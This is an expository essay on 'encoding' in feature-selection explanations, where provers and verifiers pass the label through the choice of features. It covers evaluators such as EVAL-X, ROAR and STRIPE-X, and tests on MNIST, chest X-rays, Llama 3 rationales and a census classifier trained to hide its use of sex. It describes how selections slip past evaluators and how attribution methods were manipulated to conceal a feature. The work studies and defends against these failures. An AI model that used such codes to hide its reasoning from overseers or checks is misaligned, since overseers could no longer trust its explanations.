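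The proof is short enough to sketch. Take any pair of networks in which the prover sometimes sends two or more features, and change it as follows:

1. Assign a different feature to each class. There are enough features to do this.
2. Wherever the old prover sent nothing, the new one sends nothing too, and the verifier answers as before.
3. Wherever the old prover sent something, the new one works out the class and sends the feature assigned to it. The verifier names that class with certainty.

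The log-probability of the correct label is now zero, its maximum, on the inputs in step 3, and nothing has changed on the inputs in step 2. The new pair therefore predicts at least as well as the old one and incurs a smaller penalty wherever the old prover sent two or more features, so the old pair wasn't optimal.

This argument holds whatever the values of the features, as long as the verifier can tell which feature it received and the prover is powerful enough to classify the input by itself. L2X sets a fixed limit, k, on the number of features instead of a penalty, but the same code gives it a perfect score at k = 1.

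MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, easily meets the conditions. It has ten classes and 784 pixels, and the image nearly always determines the digit. The position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, as calculated earlier, and naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. The prover could set aside 78 different pixels for each digit.

The lemma describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. Testing whether a real prover and verifier learn such a code requires a verifier that hasn't learned it.

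### Choosing a judge that cannot read the code

An ordinary classifier trained on complete images is the obvious candidate, but it was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and classifiers differ in how they react to blanks. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compares two networks on small photographs with random parts masked. The prediction of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, soon changes, while that of a vision transformer stays the same even with large parts gone. A low score might therefore reflect the classifier's reaction to blanks much more than the evidence.

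Another option is to train a fresh verifier on the prover's certificates, but this verifier can learn the same code as the first, even though it took no part in the original training. For example, if the prover marks every 7 with a pixel in the top left corner, the fresh verifier is trained on thousands of certificates with that pixel, all labelled "7", and learns the code.

The popular benchmark ROAR ("remove and retrain") has this weakness in a different form. It blanks out the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new classifier on what is left, and treats a large fall in accuracy as a sign of a good attribution. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much the blanks alone reveal about an image's class. They gave a classifier only the masks for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small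 photographs in ten classes. The masks show which pixels were selected but not their colours. For one attribution method, the classifier reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a classifier that saw the full images.

No verifier had trained with these attribution methods, so this is encoding without collusion. Some of it is also visible to a human reader, who could recognise a mask that traces the outline of a horse. But the encoding still makes the benchmark unreliable. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. When they filled each gap with a blend of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, to make the gaps harder to spot, the correlation rose to 0.61.

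EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, instead trains an evaluator to predict the label from random subsets of features. A fair coin toss for each feature of each image decides whether the evaluator sees it. Because the tosses are independent of the image and its label, whether a feature is visible gives no information about the label. The evaluator therefore minimises its loss by learning P(y | x_v = a), the probability of the label given only the selected values. Jethani and colleagues then show the evaluator the prover's certificates and count how often it predicts the correct label.

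### Taking the prover out of the verifier's training

The same idea gives a training method, REAL-X. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs.
2. Toss a fair coin for every feature, hide the features that come up tails, and update the verifier to predict the label from the rest.
3. Let the prover select features from the same inputs, and update the prover to maximise log q(y | x_s) − λ · (number of features selected).

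The prover still learns from the verifier, but the verifier is never trained on the prover's selections. If the prover starts to mark 7s with a corner pixel, the verifier cannot learn what the pixel means, so the prover gets no reward for it. Jethani and colleagues found that finishing the verifier's training before starting the prover's works about equally well.

To check that any improvement came from this change, they built a control called BASE-X. It has the same penalty and the same way of estimating gradients as REAL-X, but trains the two networks jointly. These are the results on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

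| Method | Accuracy with its own verifier | EVAL-X accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

A classifier that saw every pixel scored 97.8 per cent. L2X came within two points of that with a single pixel per image. According to Puli and colleagues, the pixel it sent was a black one from the background. (For this to work, the verifier must be able to tell a black pixel from a hidden one. If the image stored both as zero, a certificate with one black pixel would look just like an empty one.)

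The evaluator's 11.4 per cent is what one would get by ignoring the certificate and always answering "1", because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s. A reader can also tell that L2X relied on a code without trusting the evaluator. A black-or-white pixel in a fixed place allows only two different answers, which can be right for at most about 22 per cent of these digits, so the rest of the 96 per cent has to come from the choice of pixel.

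BASE-X has the same problem as L2X. It signalled some digits, particularly 1 and 7, by sending a few pixels or none. An empty certificate also conveys information, as in the proof of the lemma.

I would be more careful about INVASE.

 

Jethani and colleagues saw that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, and attributed this to poor optimisation. A selection that hardly varies can't encode much about the digit, so much of the 43-point gap probably has another cause. The evaluator may be bad at classifying digits from those pixels.

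REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its prover trained with a verifier that learned in the same way as the evaluator. Its accuracy still drops by seven points when the evaluator replaces the verifier. Both networks approximate the same probabilities, so the drop probably occurs because the prover adapted to its own verifier's mistakes.

### How choosing a small certificate favours a code

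Jethani and colleagues chose how many pixels each method could send. For L2X, they tried limits of 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200, and took the smallest certificates that kept accuracy within 5 per cent of that of a classifier given the whole image. This rule is sensible if the certificates are honest, but with joint training it selects the setting with the most efficient code. L2X was limited to one pixel because its accuracy at one pixel was so high.

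Karner's experiments suggest that small certificates also make a code more likely to develop. Karner used L2X to explain six simple models, each of which adds up 16 independent random inputs with different weights. Each input is as likely to be positive as negative, so knowing which inputs the prover sent should not help predict the total. Karner therefore trained a new network to predict the total from the selection alone, without any of the values, which it could do only if the selection contained a code.

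In all six models, the code was strongest when even the most important inputs that fit in the certificate accounted for less than half of the variation in the total. When all 16 inputs mattered equally, this was true for certificates of up to seven inputs. In one model, six inputs mattered much more than the rest, and the code disappeared when the prover could send exactly six. Karner's explanation is that those six were clearly the best selection, so the prover sent them nearly every time and its choice could not carry a code. Karner is cautious about generalising from these tiny linear models, but the pattern fits MNIST, where a single pixel can provide almost no honest evidence.

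### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

Jethani and colleagues also tried the methods on a medical task with 5,600 chest X-rays, about half normal and half showing cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose it by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so useful evidence should include the edges of both. The provers selected small blocks of the image instead of single pixels.

Two expert radiologists then looked at the selections for 50 of the X-rays, with the four methods in random order. They ranked the methods by whether the selected blocks gave enough information for a diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed.

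| Method | Accuracy with its own verifier | EVAL-X accuracy | Radiologists' average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 75.0 | 54.0 | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 74.3 | 52.3 | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 74.3 | 51.7 | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | 75.0 | 70.3 | 1.08 |

The four methods are indistinguishable by the usual measure, and all come close to the 78.0 per cent of a classifier given the whole X-ray. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods fall to about the accuracy of random guessing. Each of these scores has a standard error of nearly three points because there are only 300 test images, so the order among those three means little, but the gap between them and REAL-X is far too large to be due to chance.

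The 78.0 per cent figure also suggests that the label is hard to determine from the image, so the lemma's main assumption may not hold here. This doesn't seem to matter much in practice, because a prover that is right three times out of four can still signal its best guess.

The radiologists' rankings are the most convincing part of the study, because the radiologists had no connection with the training of any verifier. They ranked REAL-X first for almost every X-ray. But a rank shows only that one selection was better than another, so a method could come first without giving enough evidence for a diagnosis. The methods also didn't all send the same number of blocks. L2X was limited to ten, while the penalty determined the number for the others, and a radiologist will prefer to see more of the heart.

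### What random subsets cost

A jointly trained verifier only has to classify from the certificates its prover sends, while a verifier trained on random subsets has to work with any subset. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for each. With 784 pixels there are about 10²³⁶, so a single network has to handle them all.

Jethani and colleagues saw a drawback of this kind on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, where they knew which features were relevant. Between 2.6 and 10.7 per cent of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 per cent for INVASE. They attribute the difference to requiring the verifier to predict well from random selections. But REAL-X also selected more of the relevant features, including the control-flow feature that the other methods often left out.

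The coin tosses also produce subsets of the wrong size. Tossing a fair coin for each of 784 pixels reveals about 392 of them, with a standard deviation of 14. Over 500 passes through 60,000 training images, the verifier is trained on 30 million random subsets, almost certainly none with fewer than 300 pixels. In theory it learns the right probability for every subset, but for a certificate of one pixel, or even 50, it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. Drawing the size of the subset first, and then the pixels, would train it on more small subsets.

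An EVAL-X evaluator needs training only once per dataset and can then assess any number of provers, which limits the computing time. ROAR trains new classifiers for every attribution method it evaluates. This took Rong and colleagues about 3,900 seconds for a single method, compared with 33 seconds for their own test, which needs no retraining.

However, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* repeats the ROAR paper's warning that a retrained model is a substitute for the model one set out to explain, and that findings about it may not hold for the original. The same applies to any verifier trained on random subsets. It estimates what the selected values reveal about the label, which is what someone studying enlarged hearts wants to know. But someone who wants to know why a particular hospital's classifier gave a particular answer would at least have to train the verifier on that classifier's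 outputs, and even then would learn about an imitation of it.

Separate training may not remove the code either. Karner trained a verifier on random subsets, froze it, and then trained the prover, which is the variant of REAL-X that Jethani and colleagues had found to work. In the six linear models, the selection alone still predicted the total about as well as before, and sometimes better. Karner doesn't know why, but suspects it has to do with the verifier still seeing which inputs the prover selected. Another possibility is that a frozen verifier makes small errors that depend on the selection, and the prover learns to exploit them.

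## Encoding that survives a separately trained predictor

Besides small errors in the verifier, separate training has a weakness that a more accurate verifier would not fix. A prover can encode even when the verifier knows the exact probability of the label given any set of values. The prover does this by leaving out a control-flow feature, a part of the input that determines which other parts decide the label.

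*Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with chest pain will die. One of its inputs is troponin, a blood value that indicates heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps show how severe the disease is. If troponin is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A prover can read the troponin value, send the heart scan when it is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, and never send troponin itself. A doctor reading these certificates would see relevant images but not learn why the model used a scan for one patient and an X-ray for another.

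### Why joint training drops the control-flow feature

Jethani and colleagues consider labels that come from a decision tree, where control-flow features determine which branch to follow and each leaf has a set of features that decide the label. Their lemma shows that if no two leaves have the same set, and the penalty grows with every feature sent, the best jointly trained pair leaves out the control-flow features.

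Suppose a prover sends both the control-flow features and the features at the leaf. A second prover could follow the tree itself and send only the features at the leaf. The set of features sent identifies the leaf, so the verifier can still apply the right rule and predict as well as before. The second prover sends fewer features, so its penalty is lower.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the leaves need not have different features. Suppose that the label equals a when c is 1, and the opposite of a when c is 0. Both cases need the same feature, a, so the lemma does not apply. But the prover can send c when it is 1 and omit it when it is 0, and the verifier can learn that a missing c means 0. More generally, if all that matters about a feature is which of several ranges its value falls in, the pair can omit the feature whenever its value falls in the most common range,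 without losing accuracy.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on their three synthetic datasets. In each, the sign of one of the 11 features determines which of two formulas generates the label, so that feature matters for every input. The table shows how often each method selected it, as a percentage of inputs:

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
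| Second | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100.0 |
| Third | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100.0 |

According to the lemma, the three jointly trained methods should never select the feature. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selection of it to incomplete training. L2X has a fixed limit on the number of selected features instead of a penalty, so selecting this one doesn't worsen its objective when the limit allows more features than it needs.

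Ellinson and colleagues ran the same formulas 20 times each. REAL-X again selected the control-flow feature every time, while INVASE selected it about 51 per cent of the time and L2X 58 per cent. This feature accounted for nearly everything INVASE missed. If INVASE had always selected the feature, it would have found at least 99.8 per cent of the relevant features.

Ellinson and colleagues point out that, under their theory, a pair can drop the control-flow feature half the time here, which is close to what INVASE and L2X did. For INVASE the match may be partly luck, since in single runs with correlated features it selected that feature for between 6 and 84 per cent of inputs. The range for REAL-X was 97 to 100 per cent.

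A small example shows that a verifier trained on random subsets can predict accurately even when the prover omits a control-flow feature. This contradicts a claim by Jethani and colleagues, which the earlier results seem to support.

### When the prover can send only one feature

In the tests above, REAL-X could send any number of features, with a small penalty on each (0.05 or 0.1 in the runs by Jethani and colleagues, and 0.15 in those by Ellinson and colleagues). Puli and colleagues instead limited it to one feature. Their simulation is a noisy version of the earlier three-input example, with some irrelevant inputs added. The three relevant inputs are bits a, b and c, each a fair coin toss. The label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, but is flipped with probability 0.1.

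Suppose that a and c are both 1 and the prover sends a. The verifier trained on random subsets knows nothing about the prover's habits. As far as it can tell, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label follows b, which could be anything. The verifier therefore estimates

P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The prover can see that c is 1, so it can see that this answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. If the prover sends a, its average reward under REAL-X, the log-probability of the correct label, is

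0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

If the prover sends c, the verifier can only guess, and the reward is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Sending b gives −0.44 if b equals a, and −1.12 if it doesn't. The prover therefore gets the highest reward by sending whichever of a and b is in force, and it never sends c.

This selection rule encodes, because someone who knows it can infer from the certificate "a = 1" that c is also 1, and so that the label is 1 with probability 0.9 rather than 0.7. The verifier has not learned the rule, so there is no collusion, and it still answers with 70 per cent confidence. The prover gains only by using c to choose evidence that points to the more likely label. The verifier's accuracy is 90 per cent, the highest possible given all three bits, and the only sign of the encoding is that the verifier is less confident than it should be.

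Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X followed this rule on at least 80 per cent of their simulated inputs. They calculated the best selection for each input instead of training a prover, so poor training can't be the reason. Many of the exceptions are probably ties, since a and b earn the same reward when they are equal.

REAL-X can leave out c even without a strict limit. In the three-bit example, sending c along with the bit in force raises the average reward from −0.44 to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12. If the penalty per feature is larger than that, REAL-X does better to leave c out, and if it is larger than 0.25, REAL-X sends nothing at all. REAL-X's perfect record in the synthetic tests therefore depended on a penalty low enough for the control-flow feature to be worth sending.

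Ellinson and colleagues propose a different defence, which keeps joint training but hides the selection from the verifier. Their method replaces the unselected features with values drawn at random from other inputs, rather than blanking them out. It selected the control-flow feature in almost every case, but again there was no limit on the number of features it could select.

With a limit of one, I'd expect the same problem to return.

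In the three-bit example, fresh coin tosses can replace the two bits that the prover does not send. The verifier then sees values for a and b but can't tell which is real. When they agree, it can predict the label with 90 per cent confidence, and when they differ it has to guess. The average reward is about −0.51, compared with −0.61 for a prover that always sends a and so encodes nothing. Encoding still raises the reward, even though the verifier can't see which bit the prover selected.

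### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier work had described informally:

- In position-based encoding, the position of the selected piece signals the label and its values are irrelevant. The rule that shows height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold is an example.
- In prediction-based encoding, the prover works out the label from the whole input and then sends the piece that most strongly suggests that label by itself. Take the review "The movie was not great, and my day was terrible". The prover learns from "not great" that the review is negative, but sends "terrible", because that word is more typical of negative reviews.
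- In marginal encoding, the prover uses a control-flow feature to decide what to send, and leaves that feature out. This is what happens with troponin and with c.

Training the verifier on random subsets works well against position-based encoding, because a patient's height doesn't change the predictions of a verifier that has learned only the true probabilities. It works less well against the other two kinds of encoding, where the selected values are related to the label.

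Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a prediction-based code to test whether EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random subsets, would detect it. They first had a classifier predict the sentiment of film reviews, with 92.5 per cent accuracy. They then compared how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews. If the classifier predicted "negative", the certificate consisted of the words in the review that were most strongly associated with negative reviews.

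EVAL-X predicted the right label for 83.7 per cent of reviews from ten such words, and for 92.4 per cent from 100 words. Hsia and colleagues count a method as caught if its accuracy falls by more than a tenth, so even the ten-word code narrowly escaped. The prover chose the words after it knew the answer, and many reviews contain enough positive and negative words to support either label. This weakens the argument that the words deserve a good score because they are real evidence of sentiment.

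### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for how well a test like EVAL-X detects encoding. A test weakly detects encoding if no prover that encodes can achieve the highest possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every prover that doesn't encode scores higher than every prover that does.

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain benchmark, fails both, but the name covers two procedures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the original in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It trains the new classifier on the features the prover did not select, and it is the version Puli and colleagues examine. Jethani and colleagues criticise a version that hides those features and trains the new classifier on the selected ones.

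In the three-bit example, removing the selected bit leaves c and the bit that is not in force, which is b when c is 1 and a when c is 0. These two bits give no information about the label, so the new classifier can only guess, and ROAR gives the encoding prover the best possible score. The other version also fails to detect the encoding, because a classifier trained on the selected bits reaches 90 per cent accuracy, the most that the full input allows.

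Accounts of FRESH also differ. Puli and colleagues treat it as a variant of ROAR that deletes the selected words instead of blanking them out, and this version fails for the same reason. But *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes FRESH as training a classifier only on the selected snippets. That version also fails, because a snippet consisting of the bit in force matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier needs nothing else.

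ROAR is still widely used. The version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) revised for a 2026 workshop lists many papers that rely on it and identifies a separate bias towards blurry attributions.

EVAL-X passes the weak test if scored by log-probability. It gives its highest score only if the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does. In that case, nothing else about the input, including the prover's reason for selecting those values, can add information about the label, so a prover with the highest score can't be encoding. In the three-bit example, one such prover sends c and the bit in force, and scores −0.33.

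But EVAL-X fails the strong test. It gives −0.44 to the encoding prover that sends only the bit in force, and a lower score, −0.69, to a prover that always sends c and encodes nothing. This matters whenever the certificate has to be small. If the prover may send only one bit, it cannot score −0.33, and the encoding prover has the best score available. REAL-X maximises the same quantity, so it arrives at the encoding prover.

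Even the weak guarantee fails if EVAL-X is scored by accuracy. The evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time with either the encoding prover or the one that also sends c. Jethani and colleagues mostly report accuracy, and their synthetic data show the problem. On the first dataset, BASE-X selected the control-flow feature for only 35 per cent of inputs and REAL-X selected it for all of them, yet their EVAL-X accuracies were 68.5 and 68.6 per cent. Omitting a control-flow feature can therefore have almost no effect on EVAL-X accuracy, even though the same measure revealed a one-pixel code on MNIST.

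### A penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues therefore add a term that measures encoding directly. ENCODE-METER, written φ, is

φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ].

As before, E_v records whether the prover selected exactly the subset v, and x_v = a means that the values in v are a. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and E[ ] is an average over the certificates that the prover sends. ENCODE-METER is zero if and only if the prover doesn't encode.

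For the three-bit example, take the certificate "a = 1". Someone who sees the value but doesn't know whether the prover selected it gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7. The uncertainty about the label is then 0.611 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Now suppose they learn whether the prover selected a. Half the time it did, the probability is 0.9, and the uncertainty falls to 0.325. The other half it didn't, the probability is 0.5, and the uncertainty rises to 0.693. The average is 0.509, so knowing the selection is worth

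0.611 − 0.509 ≈ 0.10 nats.

The other certificates give the same figure by symmetry. The combined score, STRIPE-X, is

EVAL-X − α · φ,

where α is a penalty weight. Puli and colleagues set it to 20 in all their experiments. This reverses the ranking:

| Prover sends | Encodes? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c and the bit in force | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit in force | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
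| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

A prover that doesn't encode can't have a lower EVAL-X score than an empty certificate, which scores −0.69 when two labels are equally common. In that case, if the estimates are exact, any STRIPE-X score below −0.69 proves that the prover encodes.

It is less clear that the ranking in the table is desirable. Strong detection ranks always sending c above sending the bit in force, even though always sending c gives the reader no information about the label, while the bit in force is real evidence with part of its context missing. A doctor would surely prefer the right scan without the troponin value to a note of the patient's hair colour.

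The guarantee is also weaker than the name suggests. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding prover, some weight is large enough to make it score below every prover that doesn't encode, but that weight depends on the prover. For example, a prover could send c and the bit in force, but leave out c when ten irrelevant coin tosses in the input all come up heads. It encodes so rarely that φ is almost zero. At a weight of 20 it would still score about −0.33, well above a prover that always sends c. Such a prover would do little harm in practice, but no single weight meets the definition of strong detection for all provers.

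### Cats, dogs and estimation error

One can calculate every probability in the three-bit example, but for real data one has to train models to estimate them. EVAL-X estimates the probability of the label given the selected values. For ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues train another network to predict which subset the prover selected, once from the values alone and once from the values and the label. If adding the label changes the prediction, the prover is encoding. A new network has to be trained for each prover.

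The experiment tested this on images made of four square patches. The two on the left show a colour, and the two on the right are photographs of a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the label says whether the top photograph shows a dog, and if it is red, whether the bottom one does. Colour is therefore the control-flow feature. When REAL-X could send only one patch per image, it sent the photograph that decided the label, rather than a colour patch, for every image in the dataset.

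Puli and colleagues also scored five selection rules they wrote by hand. ROAR's score here is the loss of a classifier trained on the remaining patches, so a higher score is better. A score of 0.69 means the classifier does no better than chance.

| Selection rule | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and deciding photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
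| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The ranking is as the theory predicts. ROAR gives two of the encoding rules its top score, EVAL-X ranks the same two above the fixed photograph, and STRIPE-X scores all three below −0.69.

The numbers are far from their exact values, though. The colour and the deciding photograph together determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would score them at 0, not −0.34. For marginal encoding, the gap between EVAL-X and STRIPE-X implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023. If both colours and both animals are equally common, and the animals are recognisable, the true figure is about 0.22, nearly ten times as high.

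Errors of this size make the penalty weight important. With exact values, a weight of 2 would be enough to push marginal encoding below the threshold, but with the estimated values it takes more than 12. A weight of around 175 would be too large, because it would also push the rule that sends the colour and the deciding photograph below the threshold. That rule doesn't encode, but its estimated ENCODE-METER is about 0.002 instead of zero. A weight of 20 falls between these limits. Puli and colleagues could check this because they knew which rules encoded, but someone testing an unfamiliar prover would not know the limits.

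A prover can also exploit errors in EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the evaluator is wrongly certain that one noise feature means "1" and another means "0". A prover that sends only noise can then get a perfect score. They also mention an experiment on retinal images in which small selections scored higher than the full image, which would be impossible with exact probabilities.

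Hsia and colleagues tried to exploit such errors. They trained four copies of the evaluator from different random starting points, and selected a single word from each review that led the copies to the desired label. The real evaluator, which they had not used in the selection, was right 84 per cent of the time from that word alone. When they instead chose the word by how much more often it occurs in one class, the evaluator was right 61.5 per cent of the time. That measure favours rare words, which may explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that separately trained evaluators share many quirks, so keeping the evaluator secret is a weak defence.

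### Llama 3

In 2024, Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 invented film reviews with the same structure as the three-bit example. The two adjectives correspond to a and b, and the closing sentence, which may swap them, corresponds to c. To score Llama 3's selections, the researchers generated 10,000 reviews and kept the 8,136 on which it made one of its five most common selections. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller language model, to make both estimates.

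On the test reviews, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114. With a weight of 20, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Any weight above about 1.7 would have given the same result. The result is also consistent with the selections, which usually leave out the closing sentence.

The prompt may be partly responsible. Its instructions to select "as few words as possible" and to include all the words Llama 3 had looked at conflict. A model that prioritizes the first will drop the closing sentence, just as REAL-X drops c when the penalty for selecting features is high. Puli and colleagues did not report results without the request for brevity.

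Puli and colleagues are concerned about the use of such explanations as training data. Researchers already train smaller models on explanations from large language models, and a small model trained on these selections might learn to ignore the closing sentence. Puli and colleagues suggest searching for better prompts or fine-tuning the large model to improve its STRIPE-X score. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a newer language model, so it is unclear whether newer models select text in the same way.

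## A census classifier that hides its use of sex

STRIPE-X depends on good probability estimates. An adversarial prover tests a certificate more directly by looking for the same certificate in an input of another class. Like the class-wise game of Chang and colleagues, the Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues makes this search part of training, but it uses one set of players for all classes. Merlin, the helpful prover, selects part of an input to get Arthur, the verifier, to name the right class. Morgana, the adversarial prover, selects part of the same input to get Arthur to name a wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent a certificate, and may answer "Don't know".

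Under certain assumptions about the dataset and about Morgana's skill, high completeness and soundness also guarantee that Merlin's certificates have high precision.

### How Morgana breaks the sea and sky code

Suppose that Merlin and Arthur have already learned the code from the boat and island pictures. Training with Morgana then undoes it in five steps:

1. Arthur answers "boat" to a patch of sea and "island" to a patch of sky.
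2. Morgana sends the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". From an island picture, Morgana sends the sea.
3. Arthur learns to avoid these errors by answering "Don't know" to both patches.
4. Merlin's patches stop working too, because Arthur can't tell who sent them.
5. Merlin switches to something that only one class contains, such as a boat's hull. Morgana can't find a hull in a picture of an island.

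Arthur's loss drives steps 3 and 4. Write A_c for the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class, and A_0 for the probability of "Don't know". The loss on Merlin's certificate is L_M = −ln A_c. The loss on Morgana's is L_Mo = −ln(A_0 + A_c), so abstaining is as good as answering correctly. Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) · L_M + γ · L_Mo,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on soundness. Merlin tries to lower L_M and Morgana tries to raise L_Mo.

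The sea patch shows what γ does. Let Merlin send the sea from every boat picture and Morgana send it from every island picture, with the two classes equally common. If Arthur answers "boat" to the sea with probability a, the average loss is

−(1 − γ) ln a − γ ln(1 − a),

which is lowest at a = 1 − γ. With γ = 0, Arthur is certain that sea means a boat. With γ = 0.67, Arthur gives "boat" a probability of only 0.33 and can safely put the rest on "Don't know". Merlin's loss for sending the sea is then about 1.1, while the loss for sending the hull can fall to zero.

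Wäldchen and colleagues always set γ above 0.5 to get good soundness. Given the calculation, that threshold seems natural, because below it Arthur's most likely answer to the sea remains "boat", although Merlin would still do better with the hull.

### The training loop

Arthur first learns to classify complete inputs. Each round of the game then goes as follows:

1. Merlin and Morgana each select at most k parts of every input. Both know the correct class.
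2. Arthur updates on the two certificates, using the loss above.
3. If Merlin and Morgana are neural networks, they update as well, each towards its own goal.
4. After a full pass through the data, Arthur trains on the complete inputs again.

Merlin and Morgana can also be optimisers, which search for the best selection for each input without any training. This matters mainly for Morgana. Once Arthur is hard to fool, a network playing Morgana gets little useful feedback, and Wäldchen and colleagues found that its training diverges. If Arthur becomes vulnerable again, the network takes time to catch up, whereas an optimiser can find the weakness at once.

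To check that Morgana really removes the code, they measured it on handwritten digits from 1 to 5. If Arthur is wrong with probability P_e on C classes, Fano's inequality limits Arthur's remaining doubt about the class to

H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(C − 1) bits.

The selected pixels by themselves may leave much more doubt than that, in which case the difference must come from Merlin's choice of pixels. For example, suppose the pixels leave 1.5 bits of doubt about the digit but Arthur is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. That error rate limits his doubt to about 0.4 bits, so the choice of pixels carried at least 1.1 bits.

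Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low as the certificates shrank, even though the pixels contained less and less information about the digit. When Morgana was included and soundness was above 95 per cent, the measured code fell to zero even for small certificates. Arthur also made more mistakes on these, as expected when a few pixels don't contain enough evidence.

### An employer who accepts only men

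In these experiments, any code arose by accident during training. Wäldchen and colleagues also tried to create one on purpose, using a well-known census dataset. They imagined an employer who accepts only men and wants to hide it. Arthur had to predict each person's sex, which was also one of the 11 columns Merlin could choose from. Merlin could send only one column per person, and received a penalty β for sending "sex".

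| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin sends | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur accepts men and rejects women |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | The same, but Morgana can fool Arthur by swapping the columns |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur accepts men and rejects women |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row repeats the sea and sky code, since every record lists both education and working hours. A woman who asked why the employer had turned her down would see her weekly hours and might conclude that she should have offered to work more.

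Requiring soundness makes this code useless, because Morgana can send a man's working hours or a woman's education. Merlin must then either accept the penalty for showing "sex" or leave Arthur without good evidence. At β = 3.5, Merlin accepts the penalty and the certificates show "sex". At β = 10, the penalty is large enough that Merlin hides the column.

Popular attribution methods failed a similar test. Wäldchen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as Arthur, and six methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, all gave sex the highest importance of any input. They then trained a new classifier for each method, with an extra objective that lowered the importance the method gave to sex. These classifiers still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, but none of the six methods still highlighted sex strongly. A classifier trained without the sex column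 reached at most 75 per cent, so the manipulated ones must still have been using it.

In the last row of the table, the code has stopped working, but Arthur's accuracy of 0.45 can't establish that no discrimination remains. Wäldchen and colleagues describe this figure as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. But Arthur has three possible answers, and "Don't know" counts as an error. An Arthur that abstained on half the records and was right about nine-tenths of the rest would also score 0.45, and would still be sorting many people by sex. The other columns do contain some evidence of sex, as the 75 per cent shows.

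The 0.45 figure is a best case for the employer, because Wäldchen and colleagues saved a version of Arthur after every pass through the data and reported the most accurate of those with at least 90 per cent soundness.

### Columns that do reveal sex

For this experiment, they had removed the marital status and relationship columns because both correlate strongly with sex. When they put the columns back and kept the heavy penalty, Merlin mostly sent the relationship column, and accuracy rose from 45 to 71 per cent.

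Morgana has no answer to this. The relationship column contains entries such as "husband" and "wife", and the record of a woman doesn't say "husband". The certificate has high precision, so Arthur can accept it without risk. (Other entries, such as "not in family", apply to both sexes, which may be why accuracy stops at 71 per cent.)

Both "husband" and the education code let the employer discriminate. With the code, an inspector sees a man's education and a woman's working hours and has no reason to think of sex, whereas with "husband" the inspector sees that the employer accepted a man because he is a husband. Morgana can force a hidden use of sex into the open, but can't judge whether an employer may use a given column. Wäldchen and colleagues leave that decision to society.

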